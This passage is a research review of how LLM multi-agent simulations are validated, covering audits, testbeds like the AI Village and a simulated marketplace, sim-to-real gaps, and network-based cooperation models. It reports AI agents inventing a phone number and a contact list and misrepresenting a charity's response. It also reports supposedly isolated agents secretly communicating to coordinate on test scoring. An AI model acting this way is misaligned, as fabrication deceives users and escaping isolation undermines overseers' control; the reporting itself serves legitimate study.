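Ye and colleagues argue that other fields have developed routine checks for their methods' weaknesses, such as repeating an analysis under different reasonable assumptions, and that LLM simulation research needs some too. This is their answer to another complaint, that every method is sensitive to something and so LLM simulations are being held to a special standard.

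Cost is a more serious obstacle. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of a simulation with 100 agents that needs 100,000 calls to a language model. One run cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, ten times each, takes 1,000 runs, or about $5,000. With the more capable GPT-4.1, one run cost $100, so the same audit would cost $100,000 (Larooij and Törnberg give half a million, apparently by mistake). Ye and colleagues therefore propose that researchers run few checks on exploratory results and many on results meant to guide policy, and list what they left unchecked.

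An audit also can't show that a result transfers, because all the versions it compares may share a false assumption, such as random meetings. Levins's method has the same weakness. Larooij and Törnberg class such tests as verification, which shows that a model behaves consistently, rather than empirical validation. Ye and colleagues agree that a result that survives an audit still needs to be compared with the outside world. An audit is more informative when the result fails. If cooperation collapses when the layout changes, researchers shouldn't report cooperation as a general fact about the model, and they don't need field data to know that.

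Tests of single agents also leave a gap, because an agent's properties alone don't determine what a population will do. Researchers could look for the missing evidence in richer test environments or in the field, but Tilli would also use simulations to check predictions. Researchers would first measure the agents' properties, then predict how a group of them will behave, and then run the simulation to see whether the prediction was right. In the example, they would measure how reliably agents keep agreements, calculate a threshold of 74%, and then let actual LLM agents interact from starting shares of 70% and 80%. If keeping agreements died out from both starting points, either the measurement or the theory would be wrong.

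## The case for realistic test environments and field observation

A researcher who measures agents one at a time and then checks the resulting prediction in a simulation still hasn't observed a deployed system. Some researchers would therefore make the test as much like deployment as they can, either by running groups of the most capable agents for long periods with real tools or by watching agents work on the open internet.

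*Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that a shortage of realistic, reproducible test environments is holding back research on agents that act for different people. The foundation wants to fund environments in which agents have tools, memory, budgets and ways to communicate. These should hold a realistic number of agents, reproduce how the most advanced ones behave, contain any dangerous behaviour, and let different teams compare their methods. The foundation also wants researchers to work out in which deployment conditions people should and shouldn't trust a simulated result, which is probably the hardest requirement to meet. It accepts that there is a trade-off between scale and fidelity, and suggests using small models trained to imitate large ones.

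### An agent in the App Store

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues make a broader argument for realism in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. Standard benchmarks can overstate what agents can do, because developers can train a model for any task that is precise enough to grade automatically. They can also understate it, because a capable agent may fail on something incidental, such as a CAPTCHA. In an open-world evaluation, people can help the agent past such obstacles, and researchers read the record of what it did instead of relying on a score.

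Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that was for building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest was for checking whether Apple had replied. People stepped in five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of some login details. The agent also gave Apple an invented phone number, which could be found from the logs but not from a pass-or-fail score, because Apple approved the app.

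One successful run shows that an agent can complete a task, but not how often it would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can't rank models reliably, and that the internet changes between runs. They had also told the agent that they were evaluating it and would count avoidable requests for help. They think this may have encouraged it to invent the number, so even a test on a real platform can influence the behaviour it is meant to reveal.

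### The AI Village

In the AI Village, a public experiment by the research group AI Digest, many agents share a group chat, and each has its own computer, internet access and memory. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that 19 models pursued 16 goals there between April and December 2025. The models raised about $2,000 for charity and recruited 39 people for an experiment, but failed to include a control condition. Tekofsky also co-authored the paper on open-world evaluations, so the two sources aren't independent endorsements of the approach.

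Some of what happened would be hard to anticipate in a payoff matrix. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, the other agents came to believe in it, and the group lost more than eight hours. In another project, the agents offered charities a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits, and Heifer International politely declined. Kozobarich describes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* how the agents first treated this reply as an endorsement and eventually told others that the charity was using the tool to check more than 100 million people. Tekofsky's team searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases where an agent stated an intention to fabricate something and then did so. Agents also made false claims without any visible intention to deceive. A simulated population that divides agents into those that keep agreements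 and those that break them doesn't account for an agent that breaks an agreement because its own notes are wrong.

The Village also offers a little evidence that agents may copy successful peers, as many population models assume, if they can see who is succeeding. In a contest to play computer games, agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored higher than they would have alone. When the team repeated the contest without letting agents share information, the agents stuck with the first game they had tried. But Tekofsky calls the Village "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment". It runs only one copy of each model, with its own accumulated memories, so an observer can't tell whether a habit comes from the model or from that copy's history.

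A second fundraiser illustrates the difficulty. Tekofsky (2026) reports in *More capable AI, less money raised* that more capable agents raised only $510 in 2026. She mainly blames a drop in human interest. People could no longer join the chat, AI fundraisers had lost some of their novelty, and the agents mostly promoted the campaign to other AI systems. Nobody can rerun 2025 with the new agents to separate these causes. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the team has at least released more than a year of the agents' records to researchers, so others can check its interpretations.

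### A simulated market

A detailed simulation gives researchers more control. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market where customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for orders. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with live music. An order that meets every requirement is worth twice the dish's average price, and any other order is worth nothing. If the dish costs $11 on average and the agent pays $10, the customer gains $12 at a restaurant with live music and loses $10 at one without.

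When the market gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, customers' total gain came close to the maximum with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With an ordinary search, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced that gain by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Every model also strongly favoured the first offer to arrive. Bansal and colleagues report that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although the lowest ratio they give is 4.5. Businesses in such a market would gain more from replying quickly than from improving their food. A simulation of keepers and breakers could not have shown this, because those agents don't wait for offers.

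The market is still much simpler than a real one. The researchers set all the payoffs, and the agents don't learn from one purchase to the next. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the harm from extra search results comes partly from their own design choices. The experiments date from 2025, and newer models may be more willing to compare offers.

### Four channels

It would help to know which differences between a test and deployment matter. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, borrow an approach from robotics, where engineers have long studied why robots trained in simulators do worse in the real world. They define the gap as an agent's score in simulation minus its score on the same measure in reality, and trace it to four channels:

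| Channel | In a simple test | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | Users write in English | A user writes in Chinese, and the agent enters a Chinese value where the software expects English |
| What it can do | Each tool has a distinct purpose | Several tools overlap |
| How the world responds | Tools always work | A tool times out or returns only part of the data |
| What is rewarded | Only correct answers count | Delays and fees count too |

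Switching the instructions from English to Chinese raised GPT-5's error rate from 13.5% to 28.5% and Qwen3-Next-80B's from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often interpreted the request correctly and chose the right tool, but filled in its settings in the wrong language. Liu and colleagues want testers to vary each channel deliberately, for example by making a tool fail once to see whether the agent tries again.

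The scheme suits a single agent better than a population because it rests on a mathematical model that has one decision-maker and treats everything else as the world. A keeper's world includes partners who may be changing their own behaviour, so a tester could get all four channels right for one agent and still have the wrong mix of agents around it.

### Simulated customers and real people

Tests of customer-service agents often use a language model to play the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer instead in a common test, keeping the agent and the 165 tasks the same. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most general-purpose models were easier customers than people, because they supplied more information at the start and pushed back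 less when the agent made a mistake. They were also wordier. For example, 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

An error of that size could change the outcome for keepers and breakers. To illustrate, assume that keepers honour agreements as often as this agent completed its tasks. At 77.8%, keeping spreads once keepers exceed 86% of the population. At 63.6%, it doesn't spread whatever their share, because that rate is just below the two-thirds reliability keepers need.

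Asking the simulated customer to act more like a person can make it less like one overall. When Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, some habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *CRAB-Bench* (2026) used a different simulator designed to be more human-like, and agents' pass rates fell by 19% to 57%. That is consistent with ordinary simulated users being too easy, though the harder users were simulated too.

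Simulated customers can also make an agent look worse. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested a GPT-4o agent on retail tasks. The agent succeeded with 39% of American participants on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, and with 31% on tasks where it had always failed in simulation. Some of this may be chance, because the researchers sorted tasks by just five simulated runs each, and a success rate of zero couldn't fall any further. The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (51%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39%), and the simulation predicted results less accurately for the second group. A researcher therefore can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed amount.

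Neither study observed real customers. Both recruited people to act out assigned tasks, and someone who has actually lost a parcel may behave differently.

### Guardrails in a hotel market

Details of a simulator that are unrelated to its agents can also produce misleading results. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) simulated buyers and sellers negotiating over hotel rooms. They tested two platform rules together. One stopped sellers from asking about a buyer's budget or alternatives, and the other stopped them from forcing extras such as breakfast into the basic price. In their first version, the rules appeared to increase the combined gains of buyers and sellers at all three model sizes tested.

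But the sellers with rules also used a different form. It listed extras separately, and the software then chose the best combination for the buyer, while sellers without rules had to offer a single package that the buyer could take or leave. When Zhu and Chang gave all sellers the same form and the same way of choosing, the benefit fell from 87.4 to 7.2 units for the smallest model and from 28.8 to 23.8 for the largest. For the middle model, a gain of 35.0 became a loss of 13.9.

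Repeating conversations changed the results too. For the four buyer profiles with the largest gains, the average gain was 229 units, based on one conversation under each condition. After three new conversations each, the average was 38, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Some drop was likely, because the researchers had picked the most extreme cases, but the result still shows that a single conversation is weak evidence.

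To find out when the rules should help, Zhu and Chang replaced the language-model sellers with two hand-written programs. The first maximised profit and so already offered efficient packages. With this seller, the rules moved 44 units to buyers but reduced the combined gain by 24.5. The second forced buyers to take extras that cost more to provide than they were worth. With this seller, buyers again gained 44 units from the rules, but the combined gain rose by 18.7. Defenders of simple models can fairly cite this result, because the more realistic sellers had obscured how the rules' effect on the combined gain depends on the seller's behaviour.

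Zhu and Chang call the original result invalid and the corrected one inconclusive, but they don't conclude that the rules fail. They want researchers to check, before making claims about a policy, that agents respond to their incentives, that only the policy differs between groups, that the effect holds when the experiment is repeated, and that both sides' gains are counted. Their models were small and the same model played buyer and seller, so more capable agents might give clearer results.

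### Playing a role

The hotel sellers struggled with the first of those checks. When Zhu and Chang told a seller to press harder for profit, it asked more questions to find out what the buyer would pay, but earned 33.8 units instead of 57.5. Someone who read only the conversations might have thought the instruction was working. The test was small, with three buyer profiles.

Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that a convincing conversation doesn't show that an agent standing in for a person decides as a person would. Many different ways of making decisions can produce equally believable text. They add that group outcomes often depend less on what agents say than on what a platform shows them and who gets to act when. A simulation that only passes messages between agents can't properly test a change to a platform's recommendations. Simulating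 a deployed agent with the same model it runs on removes part of the problem, but the researcher still has to check that an agent told to seek profit actually does so.

### Realism and control

Every realistic feature adds another possible explanation for a result. Zhu and Chang found their mistake because they could change the offer form and run the market again. Long experiments with commercial models are harder to repeat. *Emergence World* (2026), a simulated environment where agents interact for weeks, releases its prompts and logs but warns that exact repetition depends on companies keeping the same model versions available.

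Field data usually lack a control group, but researchers who run a market can sometimes create one. Anthropic ran four versions of its employee marketplace at once, and employees exchanged their belongings according to the deals in one of them. Two versions used only Claude Opus 4.5 and two used a random mix of Opus and the smaller Haiku 4.5, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. Random assignment makes it easier to attribute worse prices to the weaker model rather than to differences between the employees or their goods. Researchers observing agents on a public platform normally can't assign models this way.

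Zhou and colleagues suggest a cheaper compromise for customer-service tests. Researchers would compare agents broadly using simulated customers, then repeat a smaller selection of easy and hard tasks with people. They would report whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions stayed the same.

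## Pairs, groups and networks

A customer-service test pairs one agent with one customer. Keepers and breakers also meet in pairs, and each agent is equally likely to meet any other. Deployed agents may instead deal repeatedly with the same few partners, or post to a forum that hundreds of others read. Researchers use the term interaction topology for who interacts with whom and in groups of what size. Changing the topology can substantially raise or lower the 67% threshold.

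### Meeting one's own kind

The threshold fell to 50% when a fifth of each agent's meetings were with its own kind. For the general case, suppose that an agent meets its own type with probability r and a random agent the rest of the time. A keeper then meets a keeper with probability r + (1 − r)x and earns four times that on average. A breaker meets a keeper with probability (1 − r)x and earns 2 + (1 − r)x. Setting the two payoffs equal gives the threshold share:

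(2/3)(1 − 2r) / (1 − r)

| r | Threshold share |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 73% |
| 0 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 59% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 38% |
| 0.4 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0% |

At r = 0.5, even a very rare keeper spends half its meetings with other keepers. It earns 2, as much as the breakers around it, so keepers no longer need a large initial share of the population. A negative r means that agents meet the other type more often than they would by chance. That could happen if breakers seek out keepers, which they have a reason to do because a breaker earns 3 from a keeper and only 2 from another breaker.

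Anyone who can tell the two types apart can measure r, which is the share of keepers among keepers' partners minus the share of keepers among breakers' partners. If 60% of keepers' meetings and 40% of breakers' meetings are with keepers, r is 0.2.

### Groups of five

Now suppose agents work in random groups of five. A keeper earns 4 if all four partners are keepers and nothing otherwise, while breakers still earn 2 + x. The chance that all four partners are keepers is x⁴, so keepers do better when 4x⁴ > 2 + x, which requires keepers to make up about 92% of the population. In a population with 80% keepers, a keeper earns 1.6 on average and a breaker earns 2.8.

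This looks like evidence that larger groups make agreements harder to sustain, but the result depends on how the group's work pays off. Here are four possible rules for the same group of five:

| What a keeper earns | Threshold share |
|---|---|
| 1 for each partner that is a keeper | 67% |
| 4 if at least two partners are keepers | 45% |
| 4 if at least three partners are keepers | 72% |
| 4 only if all four partners are keepers | 92% |

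Under the first rule, a keeper earns 4x on average, the same as in pairs, and the group makes no difference. Groups matter here when the payoff depends on the combination of partners rather than just the sum of what each one adds.

Assortment, the tendency to meet one's own kind, still helps keepers in groups, though possibly much less than in pairs. If a fifth of each agent's groups contain only its own type and the rest are random, the all-or-nothing threshold falls from 92% to 88%, compared with a 17-point drop for the same amount of assortment in pairs. *Cooperators Unite! Assortative linking promotes cooperation particularly for medium sized associations* (2010) also finds that the benefit depends on group size.

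### Neighbours on a network

Assortment can arise even when agents don't look for similar partners. If agents play with their neighbours on a network and also copy them, keepers tend to end up next to keepers.

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, worked out when this is enough to save cooperation. In their game, a cooperator pays a cost c for each neighbour, and that neighbour receives a benefit b. Defectors pay nothing and give nothing, so they always win in a well-mixed population. On a network where each agent has k neighbours, natural selection favours cooperation if

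b/c > k

Selection "favours" cooperation here if a single cooperator in a population of N agents takes over with a probability higher than 1/N, which is its chance if payoffs have no effect. With 100 agents that threshold is 1%, so a favoured cooperator might still fail more than nine times out of ten.

In the reasoning behind the rule, an agent dies at random and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with more successful neighbours having a better chance. Because strategies spread locally, a competing cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other neighbours than a competing defector does. That extra neighbour adds b to the cooperator's payoff, while helping all k neighbours subtracts kc, so the cooperator has the higher payoff on average if b is greater than kc.

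The derivation assumes that payoffs affect success only slightly, that the population is much larger than k, that the network never changes, and that each agent always cooperates or always defects. It also assumes that agents copy the same neighbours they play with. In simulations with 100 and 500 agents, Ohtsuki and colleagues found that the rule was a good approximation, though somewhat less accurate when some agents had more neighbours than others.

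The rule also depends on how strategies spread. If an agent counts its own success along with its neighbours' when it decides whom to imitate, b/c must exceed k + 2. If a successful agent reproduces first and its copy replaces a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation. With b = 5, c = 1 and four neighbours (k = 4), selection would therefore favour cooperation under the earlier procedure, where b/c need only exceed k, but not under either of these two.

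The keepers and breakers play a different game, so b/c > k doesn't apply to them directly, although Ohtsuki and colleagues analyse any two-strategy payoff matrix in their supplement. A ring of agents is enough to show the same problem. Suppose keepers occupy one long block, breakers occupy the rest, and each agent adds up its payoffs from its two neighbours. The keeper at the edge of the block earns 4 + 0 = 4, and the breaker beside it earns 3 + 2 = 5. Further from the edge, keepers earn 8 and breakers earn 4.

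If agents compare themselves with one neighbour and tend to copy it when it earns more, only the two agents at the edge matter, and breakers spread. Keepers spread if instead an agent leaves at random and its two neighbours compete for the place in proportion to their payoffs. When the edge keeper leaves, a breaker takes its place with probability 5/13, or 38%. When the edge breaker leaves, a keeper takes its place with probability 4/8, or 50%. The payoffs and the network are the same under both rules, and the share of keepers doesn't matter under either as long as both blocks are long.

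To apply such a result to deployed agents, a researcher would have to know how people replace their agents. Someone who compares their assistant with a colleague's is following something like the first rule, while someone who asks around for a good assistant after theirs is discontinued is closer to the second.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, allow links of different strengths and use an "effective degree", a count of an agent's neighbours that takes those strengths into account. This suits agents that have many contacts but deal mostly with a few of them. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* (2024) finds that the required b/c rises or falls when some agents update more often than others. In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (2006),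 agents can change partners, which helps cooperators.

Theorists had also found that very uneven networks, in which a few agents have most of the links, could be especially good for cooperation. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* (2007) confirms this when agents give up little to take part in an interaction, but finds that the advantage disappears when they give up a lot. For AI agents, what they give up could be the computing needed for each exchange.

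### When groups reduce to pairs

A network of pairs can't directly represent a meeting of five agents. Guo, Meng and Li (2025), in *Evolutionary game dynamics for higher-order interactions*, therefore study agents that each belong to d groups of g members. Cooperators pay c into each group's pot. Each contribution grows to b, which all the members share equally, including the contributor. In a large population where agents spread by the death-and-replacement procedure, selection favours cooperation if

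b/c > dg / (d + 1)

For an agent in three groups of four, cooperation requires b/c to exceed 3. The agent has nine neighbours, so the rule for pairs would require b/c to exceed 9. Larger groups still make cooperation harder. With three groups of ten, b/c must exceed 7.5, although the rule for pairs would require more than 27. Guo and colleagues conclude that group interactions lower the threshold for cooperation.

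However, b and c mean different things in the two games. In the game for pairs, the whole benefit goes to somebody else, while in the group game, contributors get part of their own money back. With b = 3, c = 1 and groups of four, a contributor recovers 0.75, so the net cost of contributing is 0.25, or one-twelfth for each of the three partners. Each partner receives 0.75, nine times as much. That ratio is exactly the threshold for an agent with nine neighbours in the game for pairs, and the same conversion works for any number and size of groups. The lower threshold therefore comes from how b and c are defined, and doesn't show that meeting in groups makes cooperation easier.

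*Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (Pérez-Reche, 2026) reserves the term "higher-order interaction" for an effect among three or more elements that no sum of pairwise effects can reproduce. By that definition, the all-or-nothing group of five has a higher-order interaction, and the group that pays 1 per keeper doesn't.

Pérez-Reche's review discusses two other studies of cooperation in groups. One reports that strategies coexist in a way that games between pairs can't reproduce, but it compares its groups with only one model of pairs. The other finds an abrupt shift to cooperation when there are enough cooperators at the start. He points out that many systems without group interactions also change abruptly. Keepers and breakers, for example, meet only in pairs but have a tipping point at 67%. Neither study was designed to test whether a model of pairs could produce the same result,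 so his criticism is of what readers may infer from them.

Groups may also matter because agents behave differently in them. *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks* (Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent one strategy for pairs and another for groups of three. To avoid the accounting problem, it counts a three-way meeting as two meetings in pairs and doubles the main payoffs. In this model, cooperation can increase when the agents that meet in groups also meet in pairs. An agent may also keep agreements with one partner and break them in a group, so labelling it a keeper isn't enough.

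### 1,229 students

Many of these models assume that agents copy successful neighbours. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) tested whether networks affect human cooperation as such models predict, using 1,229 students from 42 high schools in the Spanish region of Aragón. Of these, 625 played on a square lattice, where everyone had four neighbours, and 604 played on an uneven network, where they had between two and 16.

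In each round, a student chose one action to use with all neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 each. A defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing. Theory predicted a high level of cooperation with these payoffs, particularly on the uneven network. After each round, students saw what their neighbours had done and how much they had earned per link.

Cooperation followed almost the same curve on both networks, starting at about 60%, dropping quickly to about 40% and then drifting down to about 30%. In a control phase, where the computer gave students new neighbours every round, cooperation was low from the start.

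The students' decisions explain why the prediction failed. A cluster of prosperous cooperators can't spread if nobody copies high earners, and the neighbours' earnings didn't help to predict what a student would do next. The neighbours' actions did, at least for students who had just cooperated, who were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated too. Students who had just defected showed no such pattern and, if anything, took advantage of cooperative neighbours.

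*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had predicted this outcome with an earlier model. It replaced the copying rule with decision rules observed in people, and obtained the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. Those rules came from a smaller lattice experiment, *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* by Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010). Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) also found that a fixed lattice didn't promote cooperation in another experiment with 400 people, *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*.

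Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues limit their conclusion to people. They expect very different results if participants could choose their own partners, and smaller experiments support this expectation. The uneven network had few students with many neighbours, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well-connected people behave.

### LLM agents in the students' places

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated the experiment with language models in place of the students. They used the same networks and payoffs, but named the two actions "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise a prisoner's dilemma. The nine open models they tried on the lattice cooperated at very different rates. For the rest of the study they mainly used a version of Meta's Llama 4, because its average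 cooperation rate was closest to the students'.

The table shows average cooperation, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets, in percentage points:

| | Students | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, same neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven network, same neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Lattice, new neighbours each round | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
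| Uneven network, new neighbours each round | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The LLM agents reproduced the early decline in cooperation and the similarity between the two fixed networks. The match in average cooperation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the model for its average. Even so, the model cooperated 8 to 9 points less than the students on the fixed networks. The agents were also more alike than the students, especially on the lattice.

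The agents also made decisions differently from the students. On the fixed lattice, the probability that an agent that had just cooperated would do so again differed from the students' by an average of 39 percentage points across levels of cooperation among the neighbours. Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random reduced this difference to 25 points. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that a simulation can match a group's behaviour without matching how its members decide. Such a simulation might wrongly predict the effect of a change in incentives.

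The study tested whether language models can stand in for people, but its more useful result for research on AI agents is how the models responded to the networks. The kind of network changed the models' cooperation by only 2 points when neighbours were fixed. When neighbours changed every round, it changed the models' cooperation by 12 points, compared with 3 for the students. Topology can therefore affect how LLM agents cooperate, though the open models in this study are well behind the strongest ones now in use.

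Neither experiment shows what happens when users replace their agents. The students and the LLM agents chose moves in a game, and nobody replaced a low-earning agent with a copy of a higher-earning neighbour. If users copy one another's successful agents, a network could still affect which agents spread, even if the agents ignore their neighbours' earnings.

### Truth-tellers among deceivers

*Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026) simulates that kind of copying to compare two ways of fighting deception. Its 900 agents can be deceivers, truth-tellers or investigators, which are honest and give up some payoff to check what others tell them. At the settings used for the main results, a deceiver gains 0.1 at a truth-teller's expense, an investigator gains 0.15 at a deceiver's expense, and a truth-teller gains 0.25 at an investigator's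 expense because it does no checking. As in rock-paper-scissors, each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third.

The researchers then fix some agents as permanent truth-tellers or permanent investigators and observe the rest. Adding truth-tellers made deception more common among the other agents over a broad range, because it gave deceivers more victims. Adding investigators made truth-telling more common. The largest effects occurred at these shares of permanent agents:

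| Network | Truth-tellers: share added, and resulting deception | Investigators: share added, and resulting truth-telling |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 13%, 85% | 29%, 66% |
| Scale-free (very uneven) | 2%, 89% | 1%, 74% |
| Fully connected | 30%, 70% | 20%, 80% |

Each of the two effects had the same direction on all three networks. The share of permanent agents that had the largest effect varied widely across the networks, and raising the share further weakened the effect. Someone who had simulated only the fully connected population might have concluded that a 2% share of truth-tellers is too small to matter much.

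However, the two populations differ in more than who meets whom. Agents add up their payoffs over all their partners, so an agent's total comes from 899 partners in the fully connected population and only four on the lattice. The larger totals make agents copy higher earners much more strictly. Song and colleagues could separate this effect from that of who meets whom by repeating the simulation with average payoffs. The agents are also rule-based, and the investigators' advantage over deceivers is an assumption of the model.

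### Agents that were meant to be separate

A modeller has to decide which agents can interact, and that can be hard to know in advance. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages. It counted more than 70,000 messages and files on their main message board between 8 and 13 July.

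Anyone on the board could read the others' posts, so one message could reach hundreds of agents. Some agents formed teams with others that had the same task. Larger projects, mostly about how the test would be scored, involved dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks. One agent sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced to that agent.

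This was a many-to-many network with a hub and some grouping by task. A simulation based on the intended design would have included no contact between agents. METR warns that its records are incomplete, that the agents also used other boards, and that it relied on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the data. Those problems affect the detailed figures more than the basic finding that the agents were in contact.

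### Measuring Moltbook

Researchers can observe a network of agents directly on Moltbook, the social platform for AI agents, but they disagree about its structure. Hou and Ji collected replies on 2 February 2026 and found 161,320 links among 17,417 agents, or about 18.5 links per agent, counting both incoming and outgoing. Agents that interacted with the same partner often interacted with each other too, and the network had clearly separate communities, but few links ran in both directions.

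*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026), published in May, reports an average of 4.2 connections per agent, few closed triangles and only weak communities. Its figures for connections and density imply a network of a few hundred agents, so the two studies may describe different parts of the platform. Neither covers most of it. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cites more than 1.5 million sign-ups by the day Hou and Ji collected their data, and their network contains about 1% of that number.

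This disagreement would affect any prediction made with b/c > k. If k is the average number of connections, cooperation would need benefits of more than 4.2 times the cost according to one study and up to 18.5 times according to the other. But the rule isn't suited to Moltbook, because links there are mostly one-way and nobody has shown that agents copy the agents they reply to.

The uneven distribution of attention that Hou and Ji found is also a problem for the keepers' threshold, because a threshold expressed as a share of agents can be badly misleading when a few agents take part in most of the meetings. Suppose that 10% of agents account for half of everyone's meetings. If all of them are keepers, along with 40% of the others, only 46% of agents are keepers, but an agent's partner is a keeper 70% of the time, so keepers earn more per meeting and spread. If all of them are breakers and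 90% of the others are keepers, 81% of agents are keepers, but an agent's partner is a keeper only 45% of the time, and keeping dies out.

Researchers also disagree about who is on the platform. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats all of the more than two million registered accounts as agents, with no people taking part. Hou and Ji call the platform a hybrid system because people write the agents' instructions and goals. If people also decide which agents to keep using, strategies may spread through users' conversations with each other, which the reply network doesn't include.

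### Experiments that vary the contacts

More network measurements would help, but Pérez-Reche argues that observations can't identify the mechanism behind a pattern without further assumptions, detailed timing data, or interventions. For example, a daily log could make a series of exchanges between pairs look like a group meeting. Researchers would therefore need to run the same LLM agents with the same payoffs under different, randomly assigned patterns of contact.

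The running example suggests two such tests. In the first, 55% of the agents start as keepers, and keeping should die out if agents meet at random but spread if r is 0.2. In the second, 80% start as keepers, and keeping should spread in pairs but die out in all-or-nothing groups of five. Each test should have one version where users can see what other agents earn and switch to a more successful one, and one where they can't. If the contact pattern matters only when users can switch, its effect comes from copying. A third version should let agents choose their partners, because Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues expected that to change their result.

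## Fixed strategies and agents that learn

In those tests, an agent's strategy changes only when its user replaces it. Deployed agents can change in three different ways:

1. Copying. Users switch to strategies that have worked well for others, so the shares of existing strategies change but nothing new appears.
2. Learning during use. An adaptive agent changes its own strategy in response to what it experiences, for example after a partner cheats it.
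3. Retraining or replacement. A developer updates a model, which changes every agent that runs on it at once and may give them a strategy that no agent had before.

The replicator equation describes how strategies spread by copying. If 60% of agents are keepers, it predicts that keeping dies out, because 60% is below the 67% threshold. But suppose a fifth of all agents run on one company's model and are all breakers. If an update turns them into keepers, the share of keepers jumps to 80% and keeping spreads. The threshold is still correct, but the prediction was wrong because it left out the update.

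### Ten rounds with the same partner

An agent can also react to its partner without learning, because a fixed strategy can depend on what has happened so far. In the running example, suppose each meeting lasts ten rounds and a keeper stops cooperating after the first breach. Two keepers each earn 4 per round, for a total of 40, and two breakers each earn a total of 20. When a keeper meets a breaker, the keeper earns 0 in the first round and the breaker earns 3. Both then break for the remaining nine rounds and earn 2 in each, so the keeper ends with 18 and the breaker with 21.

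The threshold share is (20 − 18) / (40 − 21 + 20 − 18) = 2/21, or about 10%. For a meeting of n rounds, it is 2/(2n + 1):

| Rounds per meeting | Threshold share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 5 | 18% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 1% |

A keeper now loses only 2 points by trusting a breaker, while a breaker gives up 19 points by cheating a keeper. This change is much larger than any fine considered so far, and it comes entirely from letting a fixed strategy respond to its partner.

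Learning complicates the result because an agent has to try different actions to learn. If keepers experiment with a breach in 5% of rounds, and any breach ends cooperation, the threshold rises to 15%. The larger effect is on the keepers' earnings from meeting each other, which fall from 40 to about 32 per meeting.

Learners may also find strategies that the researcher left out. Suppose an agent earns 4.5 instead of 3 for cheating a keeper, the change that made keeping hopeless in single-round meetings. Over ten rounds, keepers can still spread among agents that always break, and the threshold is again about 10%. But an agent that keeps for nine rounds and breaks in the last one earns 40.5 from a keeper, half a point more than another keeper would. Once that strategy is common, agents do better by breaking from the ninth round, and then from the eighth. A simulation that includes only keepers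 and agents that always break would miss this.

### When learning follows the replicator equation

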